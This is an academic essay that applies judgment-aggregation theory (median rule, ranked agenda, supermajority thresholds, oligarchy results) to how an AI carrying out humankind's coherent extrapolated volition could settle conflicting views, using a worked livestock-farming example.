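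Sometimes there is a good reason to settle questions in a particular order. Some questions may be more basic than others, courts have to follow precedent, and a government that has promised low taxes loses credibility if it breaks the promise. An AI acting for humankind, however, would mostly meet questions as events raised them. Suppose a dispute about fishing forces it to settle *p* one year, and a proposal to end livestock farming forces it to settle *r* the next. The base accepts *p* and then rejects *r*, so from then on it must reject *q*. If the first dispute had been about enforcement, the base would have accepted *q* and had to reject *p*, even though everyone's values were the same.

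List mentions the opposite policy, in which the group keeps its newest answer and revises its earlier ones. The group still has to decide which earlier answer to withdraw.

### Letting the larger majorities win

The votes can set the order in which questions are decided, with the largest majority first. *A partial taxonomy of judgment aggregation rules and their properties* (Lang, Pigozzi and colleagues, 2015) calls this the ranked agenda rule. The rule gives no order when the three groups are equal thirds, because all three majorities are the same size. But if reformers make up 30 per cent of the base, non-enforcers 36 per cent and sceptics 34 per cent, then 70 per cent reject *r*, 66 per cent accept *p* and 64 per cent accept *q*. The base first rejects *r*, then accepts *p*, and must therefore reject *q*.

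The idea behind this is that larger majorities should override smaller ones when they conflict, because the group's judgments then have more support overall. In *Majority rule in the absence of a majority*, Nehring and Pivato (2019) make this idea the basis of their account of what majority rule should mean when the majority's answers are inconsistent.

Another rule compares whole sets of answers. The distance between two sets is the number of questions on which they differ, and the group adopts the consistent set with the smallest total distance from its members' sets. Gabriella Pigozzi introduced the rule to this field in 2006, adapting a method that computer scientists use to combine conflicting sources of information. It is now usually called the median rule because the median of a list of numbers also has the smallest total distance from them.

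Any two of the three blocs in the livestock base differ on exactly two questions. With shares of 30, 36 and 34 per cent, the reformers' view is therefore at a distance of 2 × (36 + 34) = 140 for every hundred people. The table gives the total for each consistent set of answers:

| *p*, *q*, *r* | Equal thirds (per 3 people) | 30, 36 and 34 per cent (per 100) | 30, 34 and 36 per cent (per 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
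| yes, yes, yes | 4 | 140 | 140 |
| yes, no, no | 4 | 128 | 132 |
| no, yes, no | 4 | 132 | 128 |
| no, no, no | 5 | 160 | 160 |

When a third of the members hold each view, the three views tie. In the next column the non-enforcers' view wins, so the base accepts *p* and rejects *q*, although 64 per cent of its members accept *q*. In the last column, 2 per cent of members have moved from the non-enforcers to the sceptics, and both answers reverse.

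The base rejects *r* in both of those columns, but that isn't guaranteed. As long as nobody rejects both premises, the median rule adopts the view of the largest bloc. If the reformers had 34 per cent and the other blocs 33 per cent each, the AI would end livestock farming against the wishes of 66 per cent of the base.

### Ties, errors and computing time

Many rules for combining judgments can produce ties, and Slavkovik and Jamroga (2018), in *Iterative Judgment Aggregation*, say that researchers have hardly studied how to break them. An exact tie is very unlikely in a base of eight billion people, but narrow margins are a more serious problem. With shares of 30, 36 and 34, the base's answers on *p* and *q* reverse if slightly more than one person in a hundred moves from the non-enforcers to the sceptics. An AI that misread that many people would get both answers wrong, and it would be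 remarkable if anyone could extrapolate human values so accurately. Simple majority voting also flips at narrow margins, but here about two thirds of the base accept each premise, and only the gap between the two majorities is narrow.

The median rule can also be hard to compute, mainly when there are many questions, since 100 logically independent questions have more than 10³⁰ possible sets of answers. Adding people adds little work, because the AI needs only the total support for each proposition. Endriss, Grandi and Porello (2012), in *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation*, prove that finding the closest consistent set is at least as hard as a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly in every case. The premise-based procedure only requires counting the votes on the premises and checking what follows from them.

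This is a worst-case result, and Endriss and colleagues also show how to write the task in a standard form that existing optimization software can work on. But an approximate solution might be of little use. In the livestock example, the best and second-best sets of answers have totals of 128 and 132 but disagree about both *p* and *q*.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Umberto Grandi with a variant that needs less computation because it considers only the sets of answers that members actually hold. The AI would adopt the judgments of the most representative person in the base. This differs from dictatorship because the choice of person depends on everybody's views.

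### How to count a disagreement

A reformer and a non-enforcer disagree about *q*, and their disagreement about *r* follows from that, but the median rule counts two disagreements. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Conal Duddy and Ashley Piggins object that this is double counting, and propose counting the logically consistent steps between the two views instead. A reformer can become a non-enforcer in one step, because no consistent view lies between them. A non-enforcer needs two steps to become a sceptic, first rejecting both premises.

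With shares of 30, 36 and 34 per cent, the total distance is then 70 for the reformers' view, 98 for the non-enforcers' and 102 for the sceptics'. So the AI would end livestock farming, as it would under the premise-based procedure. This way of counting always agrees with the premise-based procedure on this agenda, because in effect it counts only the disagreements about *p* and *q*. Whether the AI ends livestock farming therefore depends on which of two reasonable measures of disagreement it uses.

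The alternative measure also has a fault, since the group may depart from the majority even when the majority's answers are consistent. Lang and colleagues give an example with eleven people in which the group adopts a view that three of them hold, although the majority's answers to all six questions are consistent. The median rule never departs from the majority in such cases.

But the median rule is easy to influence by adding questions. Suppose that the AI's makers ask about enforcement in two different wordings, and everyone gives the same answer to both. Suppose instead that they ask about both premises in two wordings. With the same base of 30, 36 and 34 per cent, the total distances are:

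| Questions on the agenda | Reformers' view | Non-enforcers' view | Sceptics' view | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p*, *q* and *r* once each | 140 | 128 | 132 | *p* yes, *q* no, *r* no |
| *q* in two wordings | 176 | 192 | 168 | *p* no, *q* yes, *r* no |
| *p* and *q* in two wordings each | 210 | 226 | 234 | *p* yes, *q* yes, *r* yes |

Nobody in the base has changed their mind. The rule counts the repeated question twice, so it overrules a majority on another question instead. The makers could give each copy half the weight, and Nehring and Pivato allow questions to have different weights. But most related questions only partly overlap, and someone would have to decide how much.

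### What the group still responds to

Under the median rule, the group follows the majority on every question whenever the majority's answers are consistent. Everyone counts equally, and if the group accepts a proposition, extra support for it never makes the group reject it, as long as people's other answers stay the same.

The group's answer to a question is no longer determined by its members' answers to that question alone. With shares of 30, 36 and 34 per cent, as before, the base accepts *p*. If three people in every hundred, all of them non-enforcers, come to think that enforcement is permissible, they join the reformers. The shares become 33, 33 and 34 per cent, which makes the sceptics the largest bloc. The base now rejects *p*, although nobody has changed their mind about *p* and 66 per cent still accept it. This happens because the majority for *q* has grown from 64 to 67 per cent,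 so the majority for *p* is now the smallest of the three and is the one overruled.

The median rule can even overrule a unanimous view. Suppose three people all accept *p*, and the agenda also covers four areas, such as fishing and animal experiments. Each area has two possible reforms and a claim that if *p* is true, at least one of them should go ahead. In every area, the first person accepts the claim and backs one reform, the second accepts the claim and backs the other, and the third rejects the claim and both reforms. Majorities therefore accept *p* and all four claims but reject every reform, which is inconsistent.

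To keep *p*, the group would have to overturn a two-to-one majority in each of the four areas, which would add 4 to the total distance, 1 for each area. Rejecting *p* adds only 3 and removes all four contradictions, because in standard logic "if *p*, then something" is true whenever *p* is false. The group therefore rejects *p*, the only thing on which all three people agree.

The ranked agenda rule avoids this because it settles unanimous views first, and these can never conflict. It also gives the same result in all three rows of the table above, since asking a question twice doesn't change the size of its majority. Its weakness is that two groups can reach the same result separately but a different one when they vote together. *The median rule in judgement aggregation* (Nehring and Pivato, 2018) shows that only the median rule avoids this weakness while meeting a continuity condition and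 a version of the principle that larger majorities win. The weakness would matter if an AI consulted each region separately and then combined the results. For a single count of all humankind, respect for unanimity seems more important, so the ranked agenda rule looks like the better choice.

Both rules can also improve on the premise-based procedure. When the reformers doubt the link, that procedure ends livestock farming against everyone's wishes, while the median rule and the ranked agenda rule let it continue. The base must give up *p*, *q* or the link, which are tied at two-thirds support each, but farming continues whichever it gives up.

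### Was independence ever reasonable?

Critics have long argued that independence makes no sense for connected questions. Dietrich and List ask why a panel's estimate of GDP should depend only on its members' estimates of GDP, when their estimates of productivity and employment are also relevant. The same objection applies to the livestock base, which cannot keep all three majority answers and so has to compare them to decide which to give up. Independence rules out that comparison because it requires the base to settle each question separately.

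On this view, the impossibility theorems are much less alarming than they look. The political scientist William Riker concluded, for elections, that majority rule is meaningless once the majority's answers conflict. Nehring, Pivato and Puppe (2014) observe in *The Condorcet set* that this conclusion is easiest to reach if one treats independence as non-negotiable.

This reply succeeds against independence when independence is meant as a principle of good reasoning. A thoughtful person doesn't settle connected questions separately, and it is hard to see why a group should. But independence has practical advantages. If a group decides each question separately by majority vote, nobody can change its answer to one question by adding another to the agenda, or gain by lying about their views.

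### Does it matter if people could gain by lying?

Dietrich and List proved that a rule must satisfy independence to be safe from misreporting, so every rule in this section can be manipulated in some cases. They say a person has an opportunity to manipulate when the group's answer to some question differs from their own and they could move it towards theirs with a false report.

Suppose that reformers make up 36 per cent of the base, non-enforcers 34 per cent and sceptics 30 per cent. Under the median rule, the AI will end livestock farming. The sceptics oppose that, and if a tenth of them pretend to be non-enforcers, the non-enforcers become the largest bloc with 37 per cent and farming continues. Those sceptics have to misstate their views on both *p* and *q*, claiming that animal suffering is weighty enough and that enforcement is wrong.

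Dietrich and List say that whether people would lie depends on how much they know about other people's views, and on whether they care about telling the truth as well as about the result. Endriss and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, it is very hard to compute whether a member can gain by lying under the premise-based procedure, but they warn against relying on such results for protection in practice.

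An AI that infers people's volitions collects no ballots, but people could still try to mislead it through what they write and do. One person in eight billion has little to gain from this, though an organized campaign could have more effect. Extrapolation is supposed to identify what people would want on reflection, not just what they say they want, so false claims should have little effect if it works well. A failure of extrapolation would be a more serious problem than this kind of manipulation.

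It does not, however, prevent persuasion that changes what people sincerely believe. Under any rule that counts how many people hold each view, people can gain by winning others over. When a group votes on each question separately, the way to defeat *p* is to persuade people that *p* is false. Without independence, people can also defeat *p* by changing others' minds about different questions. In the example where the base came to reject *p*, three people in every hundred had changed their minds about enforcement. A farming lobby that wanted humankind to reject *p* could therefore have campaigned for strong common authorities without mentioning animals. Its campaign would work only if the new opinions survived extrapolation, but nobody would have to lie.

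Inferring people's views also does not limit the power of whoever writes the questions. List classes both agenda setting and expressing untruthful views as manipulation, and in the livestock case either the order of the questions or a second wording is enough to change the outcome. The AI's makers could reduce this danger by fixing the list of questions, their order and their weights before anyone knew how people's extrapolated judgments divided. They could not then aim for a particular result, although the list they chose would still favour some results over others.

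## Does acting only on strong agreement solve the problem?

The median and ranked agenda rules give up independence so that they can answer every question. Yudkowsky's proposal suggests giving up completeness instead. His AI acts only where extrapolated volitions strongly agree, so the base can leave some questions open.

Dietrich and List (2006), in *Judgment aggregation without full rationality*, credit Peter Gärdenfors with the most forceful critique of the completeness condition. He thought it "strong and unnatural" and blamed it for the impossibility theorems. Dietrich and List (2007), in *Judgment aggregation with consistency alone*, point out that real groups often prefer to make no judgment. A court may be too uncertain to decide, and the UN Security Council may be too divided.

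### How high must the bar be?

Suppose the base accepts a proposition only if its support reaches some threshold. A threshold of exactly two thirds fails in the livestock case, and how much higher it must be depends on the agenda. Let *k* be the number of propositions in the agenda's largest minimal contradiction, the largest inconsistent set that becomes consistent when any one member is removed. List and colleagues explain why a threshold above (*k* − 1)/*k* always gives consistent results.

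If every member of the base has consistent views, three propositions that can't all be true can't each have the support of more than two thirds of the base. If they did, fewer than one third would reject each one, so the objectors together would fall short of the whole base and somebody would have to accept all three. The same argument works for any *k* propositions that can't all be true if the threshold is (*k* − 1)/*k*, because fewer than 1/*k* of the base would then reject each one.

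In the livestock case, the largest minimal contradiction is *p*, *q* and not-*r*, so *k* is 3 and the bar must be above two thirds. Each of the three has exactly two thirds, so the base accepts none of them and has no view on anything but the link. If people dispute the link and the base has to vote on it too, *p*, *q*, the link and not-*r* form a contradiction of four, and the bar must be above three quarters. The bar keeps rising as a conclusion comes to depend on more premises:

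| Premises the conclusion needs | *k* | The bar must be above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 66.7% |
| 3 | 4 | 75% |
| 5 | 6 | 83.3% |
| 10 | 11 | 90.9% |
| 99 | 100 | 99% |

A bar of 90 per cent fails in the earlier case of ten premises, where each tenth of the base doubts a different one. Each premise has 90 per cent support, so the base accepts all ten, yet it unanimously rejects what follows from them. *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules* (Dietrich and List, 2007) proves that the condition is exact, so if a single bar for every proposition falls short of it, some combination of views will produce a contradiction. An AI that acted for humankind over many years would keep meeting new questions, and each new logical link between them could lengthen the longest possible contradiction. So no fixed bar short of unanimity would be safe indefinitely.

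Asking people only what the AI should do, and not why, doesn't avoid this problem, because actions can conflict too. Suppose the AI has the resources for only nine of ten projects, and each tenth of the base would drop a different one. Then 90 per cent want each project, although nobody wants the AI to attempt all ten. Collective rankings can also be inconsistent. Dietrich and List derive, as a special case of their result, an older finding by Craven and by Ferejohn and Grether that pairwise votes among *k* options are sure to avoid cycles if the bar is above (*k* − 1)/*k*. With ten options, that again means a bar above 90 per cent.

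### Drawing conclusions from what the base accepts

A high enough bar prevents contradictions, but the base may then fail to accept what follows from its other views. Suppose the bar is 70 per cent, and the base is 40 per cent reformers, 30 per cent non-enforcers and 30 per cent sceptics. Then 70 per cent accept *p*, 70 per cent accept *q* and everybody accepts the link, so the base accepts all three. But only 40 per cent accept *r* and 60 per cent reject it, so the base has no view on *r*, even though *r* follows from the other three.

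The AI could draw the inference itself. This would not contradict anything the base had accepted, but it would end livestock farming against the wishes of 60 per cent of the people the AI acts for. With more premises, an even larger majority can reject the conclusion. Suppose a conclusion needs ten premises, a different 8 per cent of the base rejects each one, and the bar is 91 per cent, which is just high enough to prevent contradictions. Every premise passes with 92 per cent support, while 80 per cent of the base reject the conclusion. So an AI that reasons from strongly supported premises can reach the same result as the premise-based procedure. If it refuses to reason from them, it has to rely on *p* and *q* when it decides about fishing but ignore them when it decides about farms.

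### Unanimity, oligarchy and vetoes

Requiring the group to accept whatever follows from its judgments eliminates almost every rule that high thresholds for agreement had made available. List and colleagues prove that, for agendas containing all the logical combinations of their propositions, only unanimity, under which the group accepts exactly what all its members accept, satisfies five conditions. The rule must work for every combination of members' views, produce deductively closed judgments, decide each proposition separately, adopt the members' judgments when they all agree on everything, and let every member make a difference in at least one case.

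The proof follows that of the dictatorship theorem until it reaches the smallest winning coalition. In the dictatorship theorem, completeness reduced this coalition to one person, but without completeness it can have many members. The group accepts what everyone in the coalition accepts and takes no view on anything they disagree about, a rule called an oligarchy. If the oligarchs were one reformer and one sceptic, for example, humankind would accept *q* and have no view on *p* or *r*. Each oligarch can keep the group from taking a view, and nobody outside the oligarchy has any influence. An oligarchy treats people equally only if it includes everybody.

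Dietrich and List conclude that giving up completeness alone "does not lead very far". Dokow and Holzman (2010), in *Aggregation of binary evaluations with abstentions*, show that the kinds of agenda that force a dictatorship when a group must answer every question force an oligarchy when it may abstain. Dietrich and List prove that oligarchies are still the only possibility when individual members can abstain too. This matters for extrapolation because some people's volitions may be impossible to determine on some questions. Under unanimity, a person with no discoverable view on *p* blocks it just as an opponent would.

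The bare livestock agenda is too simple for the version of the theorem that assumes only independence, but the result holds if the rule must also apply the same standard to every proposition. Unanimity then leaves the base with the link and, if the agenda includes it, the claim that at least one of *p* and *q* is true, without settling which.

There is a reasonable argument for a rule this strict. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock describe the owner of a drilling business deciding whether to accept collective limits on drilling. He has better equipment than most of his neighbours, and a majority might set quotas at his expense. He can be sure that the others won't impose costs on him only if every decision needs everyone's consent. People have more reason to want that protection when an AI has power over everyone than when a group is setting drilling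 quotas.

But eight billion people would hardly ever be unanimous, even if reflection brought them closer together. Yudkowsky asks the reader, "are you sure you don't want a tyranny of the 95% majority?" He worries about infants and people with severe brain damage, whose extrapolated volitions might not be socially and morally complex enough to want what other people would call rescue. Under strict unanimity, each of them would have a veto over everything.

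### Yudkowsky's rules

Yudkowsky requires less than unanimity. Agreement counts for more when people hold their views strongly or base them on a settled philosophy, and opposition counts for less when it is muddled. A strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might counter a slight, muddled one held by 60 per cent. He also thinks it should be easier to counter agreement than to create it.

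The AI also needs less agreement to rule out a specific future than to steer people into one. It should be "conservative about saying 'yes'" and "listen carefully for 'no'". Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that humankind's distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive could understand. Yudkowsky thinks that would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. When humankind's course is unpredictable, the AI leaves options open. If people's volitions are too chaotic to extrapolate, it leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, suspends itself, or shuts down.

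These rules give up different conditions:

- Weighing strength and clarity brings in information that yes-or-no judgments leave out, which a later section discusses. Anonymity survives, since it still doesn't matter who holds a view.
- Making "no" easier than "yes" gives up systematicity, because different propositions face different standards.
- Leaving options open gives up completeness.
- Stopping when volitions are chaotic gives up universal domain, because for some combinations of views there is no result at all.

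Whether the rules together guarantee consistency depends on numbers that Yudkowsky doesn't give. The rule about stopping doesn't help, because by chaos he means unpredictable or self-contradictory volitions, and every member of the livestock base has a predictable and consistent view. The ten premises are a harder test, because nine tenths of humankind support each one, which most standards would count as strong agreement, and everyone rejects the conclusion. If a determined tenth can block a premise that the other nine tenths firmly accept, the base accepts none of the premises and there is no contradiction. If not, extrapolated volitions can be coherent in Yudkowsky's sense on all eleven points and still be inconsistent.

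Leaving strength aside, we can work out how far apart the standards for "yes" and "no" have to be. Dietrich and List prove that a rule with different bars for different propositions is consistent exactly when, for every minimal contradiction, the bars of its members add up to more than 100 per cent times one less than their number. The bars for *p*, *q* and not-*r* must therefore total more than 200 per cent. The easier it is to reject *r*, the harder it must be to accept the premises:

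| Support needed to reject the conclusion | Support each premise needs if there are two | Support each premise needs if there are ten |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | above 75% | above 95% |
| 20% | above 90% | above 98% |
| 10% | above 95% | above 99% |

So the AI can be very sensitive to objections without contradicting itself, but only if it accepts almost no general principles on which people differ. When the livestock base divides into equal thirds, the bars in the first row lead it to reject *r* and take no view on *p* or *q*, as the conclusion-based procedure does.

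A supermajority rule is biased against accepting propositions. With a 70 per cent threshold, a proposition is left unaccepted whether 60 per cent of people accept it or 60 per cent don't. Dietrich and List prove that, on any agenda with a few connections between its questions, a rule that has no such bias and always gives consistent results must be a dictatorship. A supermajority rule with a high enough threshold meets all the standard conditions except lack of bias, completeness and deductive closure. So on such agendas, designers who want consistency without a dictator must accept some bias, and can only choose its direction.

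### Silence is not neutral

Even when the AI leaves a judgment open, it must either close the farms or let them continue. If the base has no view on *r*, the AI does nothing, and livestock farming continues as it would after a direct vote on *r*. The non-enforcers and the sceptics get the outcome they want, and the reformers don't. If a ban had already been in force, it would have stayed in force under the same base and the same bar, since no proposal to lift it could have passed either. The result then depends on whether a ban was in force when the AI started, which has nothing to do with anyone's values.

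Goodin and List distinguish two kinds of supermajority rule in *Special majorities rationalized* (2006). An asymmetrical rule requires a supermajority for a change and otherwise keeps things as they are. Critics often call it arbitrary and conservative. A symmetrical rule requires the same supermajority for either answer and often reaches no verdict. Yudkowsky's rules are openly asymmetrical, but when somebody has to act or refrain, a symmetrical rule that reaches no verdict works like an asymmetrical one.

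Buchanan and Tullock's owner has the same difficulty. His veto protects him from collective decisions but not from what his neighbours do when there is no decision, which is why he might want collective limits. In *The Limits of Consensual Decision* (Rae, 1975), the political scientist Douglas Rae argues that people can't avoid being vulnerable to the authority of others, and that no system can give everyone a right of consent. For example, neither the reformers nor the animals consented to livestock farming.

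Goodin and List suggest ways of settling questions that a symmetrical rule leaves open, such as letting smaller groups decide. If each country decided about its own farms, countries with enough reformers could close theirs. Non-enforcers there would face bans they think nobody may impose, and farming would continue elsewhere. If each person decided, nobody would enforce anything, so the AI would in effect be following the non-enforcers. Yudkowsky rejects individual choice as a starting point for a related reason. He thinks an AI built to give each person their own wish would already have made a moral choice about infants and others whom the majority might want to protect.

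A vote against *r* commits the base to denying that *p* and *q* are both true, whereas silence lets it accept *r* later without taking anything back. A ban might also be hard to reverse, which is another reason to wait. But waiting doesn't keep options open for the animals slaughtered in the meantime.

It is also unclear which answer about livestock counts as the "no". Ending farming would greatly change how people live, so the AI could treat it as steering people into a specific future and require strong agreement. But farming is also something people do to animals, so the AI could treat a demand to stop it as a warning. Yudkowsky wants extrapolation to reveal which of today's normal practices people will come to see as crimes, and one of his possible examples is keeping chimpanzees in cages. The reformers' objection to farming looks like the kind of "no" the AI should listen for.

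Dietrich and List's condition requires the bars for *r* and not-*r* to add up to more than 100 per cent, so only one side can have the lower bar. If 40 per cent were enough to forbid something, a base divided 55 to 45 would forbid livestock farming and also forbid the AI to end it. Someone therefore has to decide in advance which side gets the lower bar, and that decision is likely to settle the matter when the base is as divided as it is on livestock farming.

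### Filling the gaps with a fixed answer

The makers could be open about this and choose a fallback answer for each question that the base leaves unsettled. An obvious choice is "no" to everything without unanimous support, which for *p*, *q* and *r* is the rule that gives every member a veto. In *Consistent Judgement Aggregation*, Nehring and Puppe (2007) call rules of this type "oligarchic with default". The group keeps a default answer to each question unless every member of a particular subgroup rejects it.

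When each question is settled separately and always gets an answer, and extra support never harms a proposition, the designer cannot choose the fallback answers for a set of reasons and the conclusion they determine. The logical connection between the reasons and the conclusion fixes those answers. The only workable fallback is "no" to all three propositions when a conclusion needs both of two reasons, and "yes" to all three when either reason is enough.

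The second case is alarming for an AI that is supposed to be cautious. Suppose the AI should act if at least one of two reasons holds, and everybody must have an equal say. The only rule of this kind then accepts a reason whenever a single person accepts it, so one person in eight billion could make the AI act. Defaulting to "no" would not work, because the base could then reject both reasons even though every member accepted that at least one of them holds.

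In a higher-stakes example from Dietrich and List, a government must judge whether a country has weapons of mass destruction, whether action against it is right if it does, and whether to take action. The only threshold rule that always gives complete and consistent answers accepts that the country has the weapons only if every minister agrees. But it takes just one minister to accept that action is right if the country has them, and just one to accept that action should be taken. They call this "a questionable aggregation rule". If the second question is instead whether action is right if and only if the country has the weapons, no set of thresholds guarantees complete and consistent answers.

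These results don't rule out a sensible fallback for each question. When the base has no view, the AI could leave farms alone without concluding that the base thinks *p* or *q* is false. It would then be acting on its makers' view about what to do when people disagree, and the judgments it had accepted from the base would remain consistent.

### Second thoughts about compromise

Yudkowsky changed his mind about his rules on agreement and influence before he finished the paper that contains them. He realised that he had confused two purposes. One was to describe a good world for people to live in, with an AI acting on what they agree about. The other was to describe a starting procedure for finding out what people would want to replace it with. He still thought the rules might suit the first purpose, but he no longer trusted them for the second.

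His reason was that if the AI changes its procedure only where agreement is strong enough, it becomes very hard to replace the programmers' first attempt with something better. The demand for compromise is part of that first attempt, and he thought people could hardly ever abolish it if abolishing it also took a compromise. He suggested that a "sufficiently strong win" might need the power to rewrite the procedure entirely, and that the starting rules should not demand "unrealistic unanimity" for such a rewrite.

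The objection about silence also applies to the AI's own design. Just as farming continues when the base has no view on livestock, the programmers' design continues when the base has no view on how the AI should work. This is awkward because the programmers are supposed to have no larger vote than anyone else. It also matters more than the livestock case, since a bad rule for changing rules affects everything that comes later, not just farms.

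Requiring less agreement for such changes brings back the original problem, because the choices that make up an AI's design are connected. Majorities might want the next version to give serious weight to animal suffering, to enforce moral limits on people who disagree, and to leave livestock farming alone. If the base votes on these features one by one, it could commission an AI with contradictory instructions.

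A vote between whole designs avoids contradiction if each design is consistent, so a design can win once more than half the base fully accepts it. That would be a natural meaning for a "sufficiently strong win", though Yudkowsky doesn't define the phrase. But the more questions a design answers, the less likely it is that half of humankind would give the same answers to all of them. The livestock case has only three questions, and the most popular set of answers has the support of one third.

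## Would informed and reflective people still disagree in this way?

The livestock example assumes that the base divides into equal thirds. The AI would count extrapolated volitions, and people who knew more and had thought for longer might divide differently, or hardly at all. Extrapolation could make each person consistent, correct factual mistakes and bring people's values closer together, and these changes affect the dilemma very differently.

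### Making each person consistent

Making each person consistent doesn't rule out the dilemma, because the theorems already assume it. It can even create the dilemma. Suppose everyone in today's base accepts *p*, *q* and the link, but doesn't want livestock farming to end. They all agree, but each of them is inconsistent, so on reflection each has to give something up. If a third become reformers and accept that farming should end, a third become non-enforcers and decide that enforcement is wrong after all, and a third become sceptics and decide that animal suffering matters less than they thought, then majorities still accept *p*, *q* and the link and still reject *r*, even though each person is now consistent.

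Logic doesn't determine which belief a person should give up. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether people would come to agree about ethics, lists other choices that reflection leaves open, such as how to weigh intuitions against a theory's simplicity. The order in which people think about the questions may matter too, just as the group's answers depended on the order of its votes. Someone who first becomes sure of *p* and *q* will end up a reformer, while someone who first becomes sure of *p* and of keeping the farms will end up a non-enforcer.

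That gives the AI's makers another kind of influence. If the AI had everybody consider *p* and *q* before *r*, it might turn the whole base into reformers, and their unanimity would come from the order of the questions. As a safeguard, Yudkowsky says that when a person's volition could develop in several directions, the AI should work out the range of outcomes, which he calls "spread", instead of picking one. Such an AI wouldn't create false agreement, but it might have to treat many people as having no settled view.

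### Correcting factual mistakes

Better information does help when people reject a premise because they are wrong about the facts. Forethought gives the example of two people who disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. The livestock case could be similar. Suppose the sceptics reject *p* only because they believe that farm animals feel very little, while the other two groups accept *p* only because they believe that the animals suffer a great deal. Once everyone knows the truth, the dilemma disappears, whatever the truth is:

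| | Accept *p* | Accept *q* | Accept *r* | Majority judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | two thirds | two thirds | one third | inconsistent |
| Everyone learns that the animals suffer a great deal | everyone | two thirds | two thirds | consistent |
| Everyone learns that they feel very little | nobody | two thirds | nobody | consistent |

If only some of the sceptics have factual doubts, the result depends on how many. If more than half of the sceptics join the reformers, a majority of the base accepts *r* and the conflict disappears. If only 40 per cent join, the conflict remains, because 80 per cent of the base accept *p* and 67 per cent accept *q*, but only 47 per cent accept *r*.

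Learning the truth can also create the dilemma. Suppose a base is one third reformers, one third sceptics whose doubts are about values, and one third people who reject both premises. Its majority judgments are consistent, since it accepts *q* and rejects *p* and *r*. But if the last third reject *p* only because they think animals feel little, they become non-enforcers when they learn otherwise. Majorities then accept both *p* and *q* but still reject *r*.

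In *Cognitive Neuroscience, Arrow's Impossibility Theorem, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lukeprog (2011) supposes that extrapolation would bring people's factual beliefs together but not their preferences. Arrow's theorem is then a problem if those preferences are only rankings, but he argues that the brain also records how strong they are. He bases the agreement about facts on a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann, which shows that rational people can't go on disagreeing if they start from the same probabilities and openly know each other's current estimates. The theorem doesn't explain why people would start from the same probabilities. For most factual questions this hardly matters, because enough evidence outweighs almost any starting point. But whether chickens suffer is partly a question about consciousness, and it isn't clear that any amount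 of evidence would settle it.

### Would people's values converge?

Yudkowsky gives several reasons to expect people's extrapolated volitions to agree more than their present ones do. One is that people would drop impulses they wish they didn't have. Another is that hatreds tend to cancel out when the AI combines them, while goodwill adds up. For example, Israelis who hate Palestinians and Palestinians who hate Israelis want opposite things, but the wishes of Gandhi and Martin Luther King reinforce each other because both men loved everyone.

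This is plausible for wars and feuds. It helps less with livestock, because all three groups could have goodwill. The reformers care about animals, and the non-enforcers may oppose coercion out of respect for people. In a reply to lukeprog's post, Mitchell Porter doubted that goodwill would survive. He thought a person reflecting alone would find reasons to abandon shared values that brought no personal benefit, and that extrapolation could end in self-interest. Yudkowsky's condition that people grow up further together is meant to prevent such isolated reflection.

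Other arguments for convergence are more general. People with very different outlooks already agree that health, wealth and autonomy are good, and attitudes to slavery and to women have improved over the last few centuries. Advanced AI might also carry moral reasoning much further. Forethought quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who compares the best human philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, because they are barely able to do philosophy at all.

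Forethought thinks none of this makes wide agreement likely. Health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so people with different ultimate aims can agree on them, but the differences will show once they have enough of both. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they want would both cure diseases, but with enough power they would build very different worlds. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and views that are close now can end up far apart after much more of it, just as two people who set off in slightly different directions are still close after ten metres but not after a hundred miles.

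Past moral progress often came from people who campaigned for themselves, as Forethought also points out, and chickens can't do that. This matters less for extrapolation than for politics, since well-informed people could know what chickens feel without hearing from them. But it makes history weaker evidence that reflection alone changes people's minds about animals.

Much depends on whether there are moral facts. If there are, Forethought thinks people are more likely to end up with the same moral beliefs but may not want to act on them. An AI that counted judgments could use that agreement, but one that counted wants, as the word "volition" suggests, might find that most people still wanted cheap meat even though everyone believed *p*. If there are no moral facts, Forethought sees little reason to expect people with different starting points and ways of reflecting to reach the same moral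 views.

Some writers on AI reject the hope of convergence. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) denies that people build their ethics on a shared human core. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) criticises extrapolated volition for assuming that there is a single underlying set of values to discover. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which proposes that AI should support human flourishing, does not assume that extrapolation would lead to one settled idea of flourishing.

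The criticism about a hidden set of values fits some of Yudkowsky's phrases better than it fits his proposal. He thinks it "quite unlikely" that there is one unifying moral theory, and he accepts that the AI might find nothing that humankind can be said to want.

But lasting disagreement doesn't have to produce the dilemma. Forethought asks whether people would agree closely enough to make the future nearly as good as it could be, a much higher standard than avoiding contradiction. To avoid the dilemma in the livestock case, reflection only has to eliminate one of the three positions. If there were no non-enforcers, everyone who accepted *p* would also accept *q*, so any majority for *p* would be a majority for *r*. This could happen, because most non-enforcers presumably support laws against cruelty to children, and some might find that they can't explain why cruelty to animals is different.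 Others would reply that people can reasonably disagree about animals but not about children.

Reflection might also line people's views up along a single scale, which would make majority judgments consistent. People who had grown up further together might come to share a sense of what they disagree about. But reflection could just as easily undo existing alignment. Many people take their views on animals and on authority from the same party or church, and they might separate the two questions if they considered each on its merits. Forethought illustrates how strong such influence can be with the Mormon church, which gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. List and colleagues, writing about vague words, call alignment a very demanding condition and see no reason to expect it when disagreement has several sources.

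### Why ask for a rule that works for every division?

A court needs a rule that works for the many cases it hears, but humankind has only one set of extrapolated judgments. If majority voting gives consistent results for that set, its failure on other sets may not seem to matter, and universal domain then looks like an unreasonable requirement.

But the AI's makers have to choose a rule before they know the judgments. If they wait until the AI has worked out everyone's views, they can see what each rule would produce and choose the rule that gives the result they want. Yudkowsky calls searching through possible designs for one that suits you "gerrymandering". He would allow the makers about three tries, which he equates to 1.6 bits of influence over the future.

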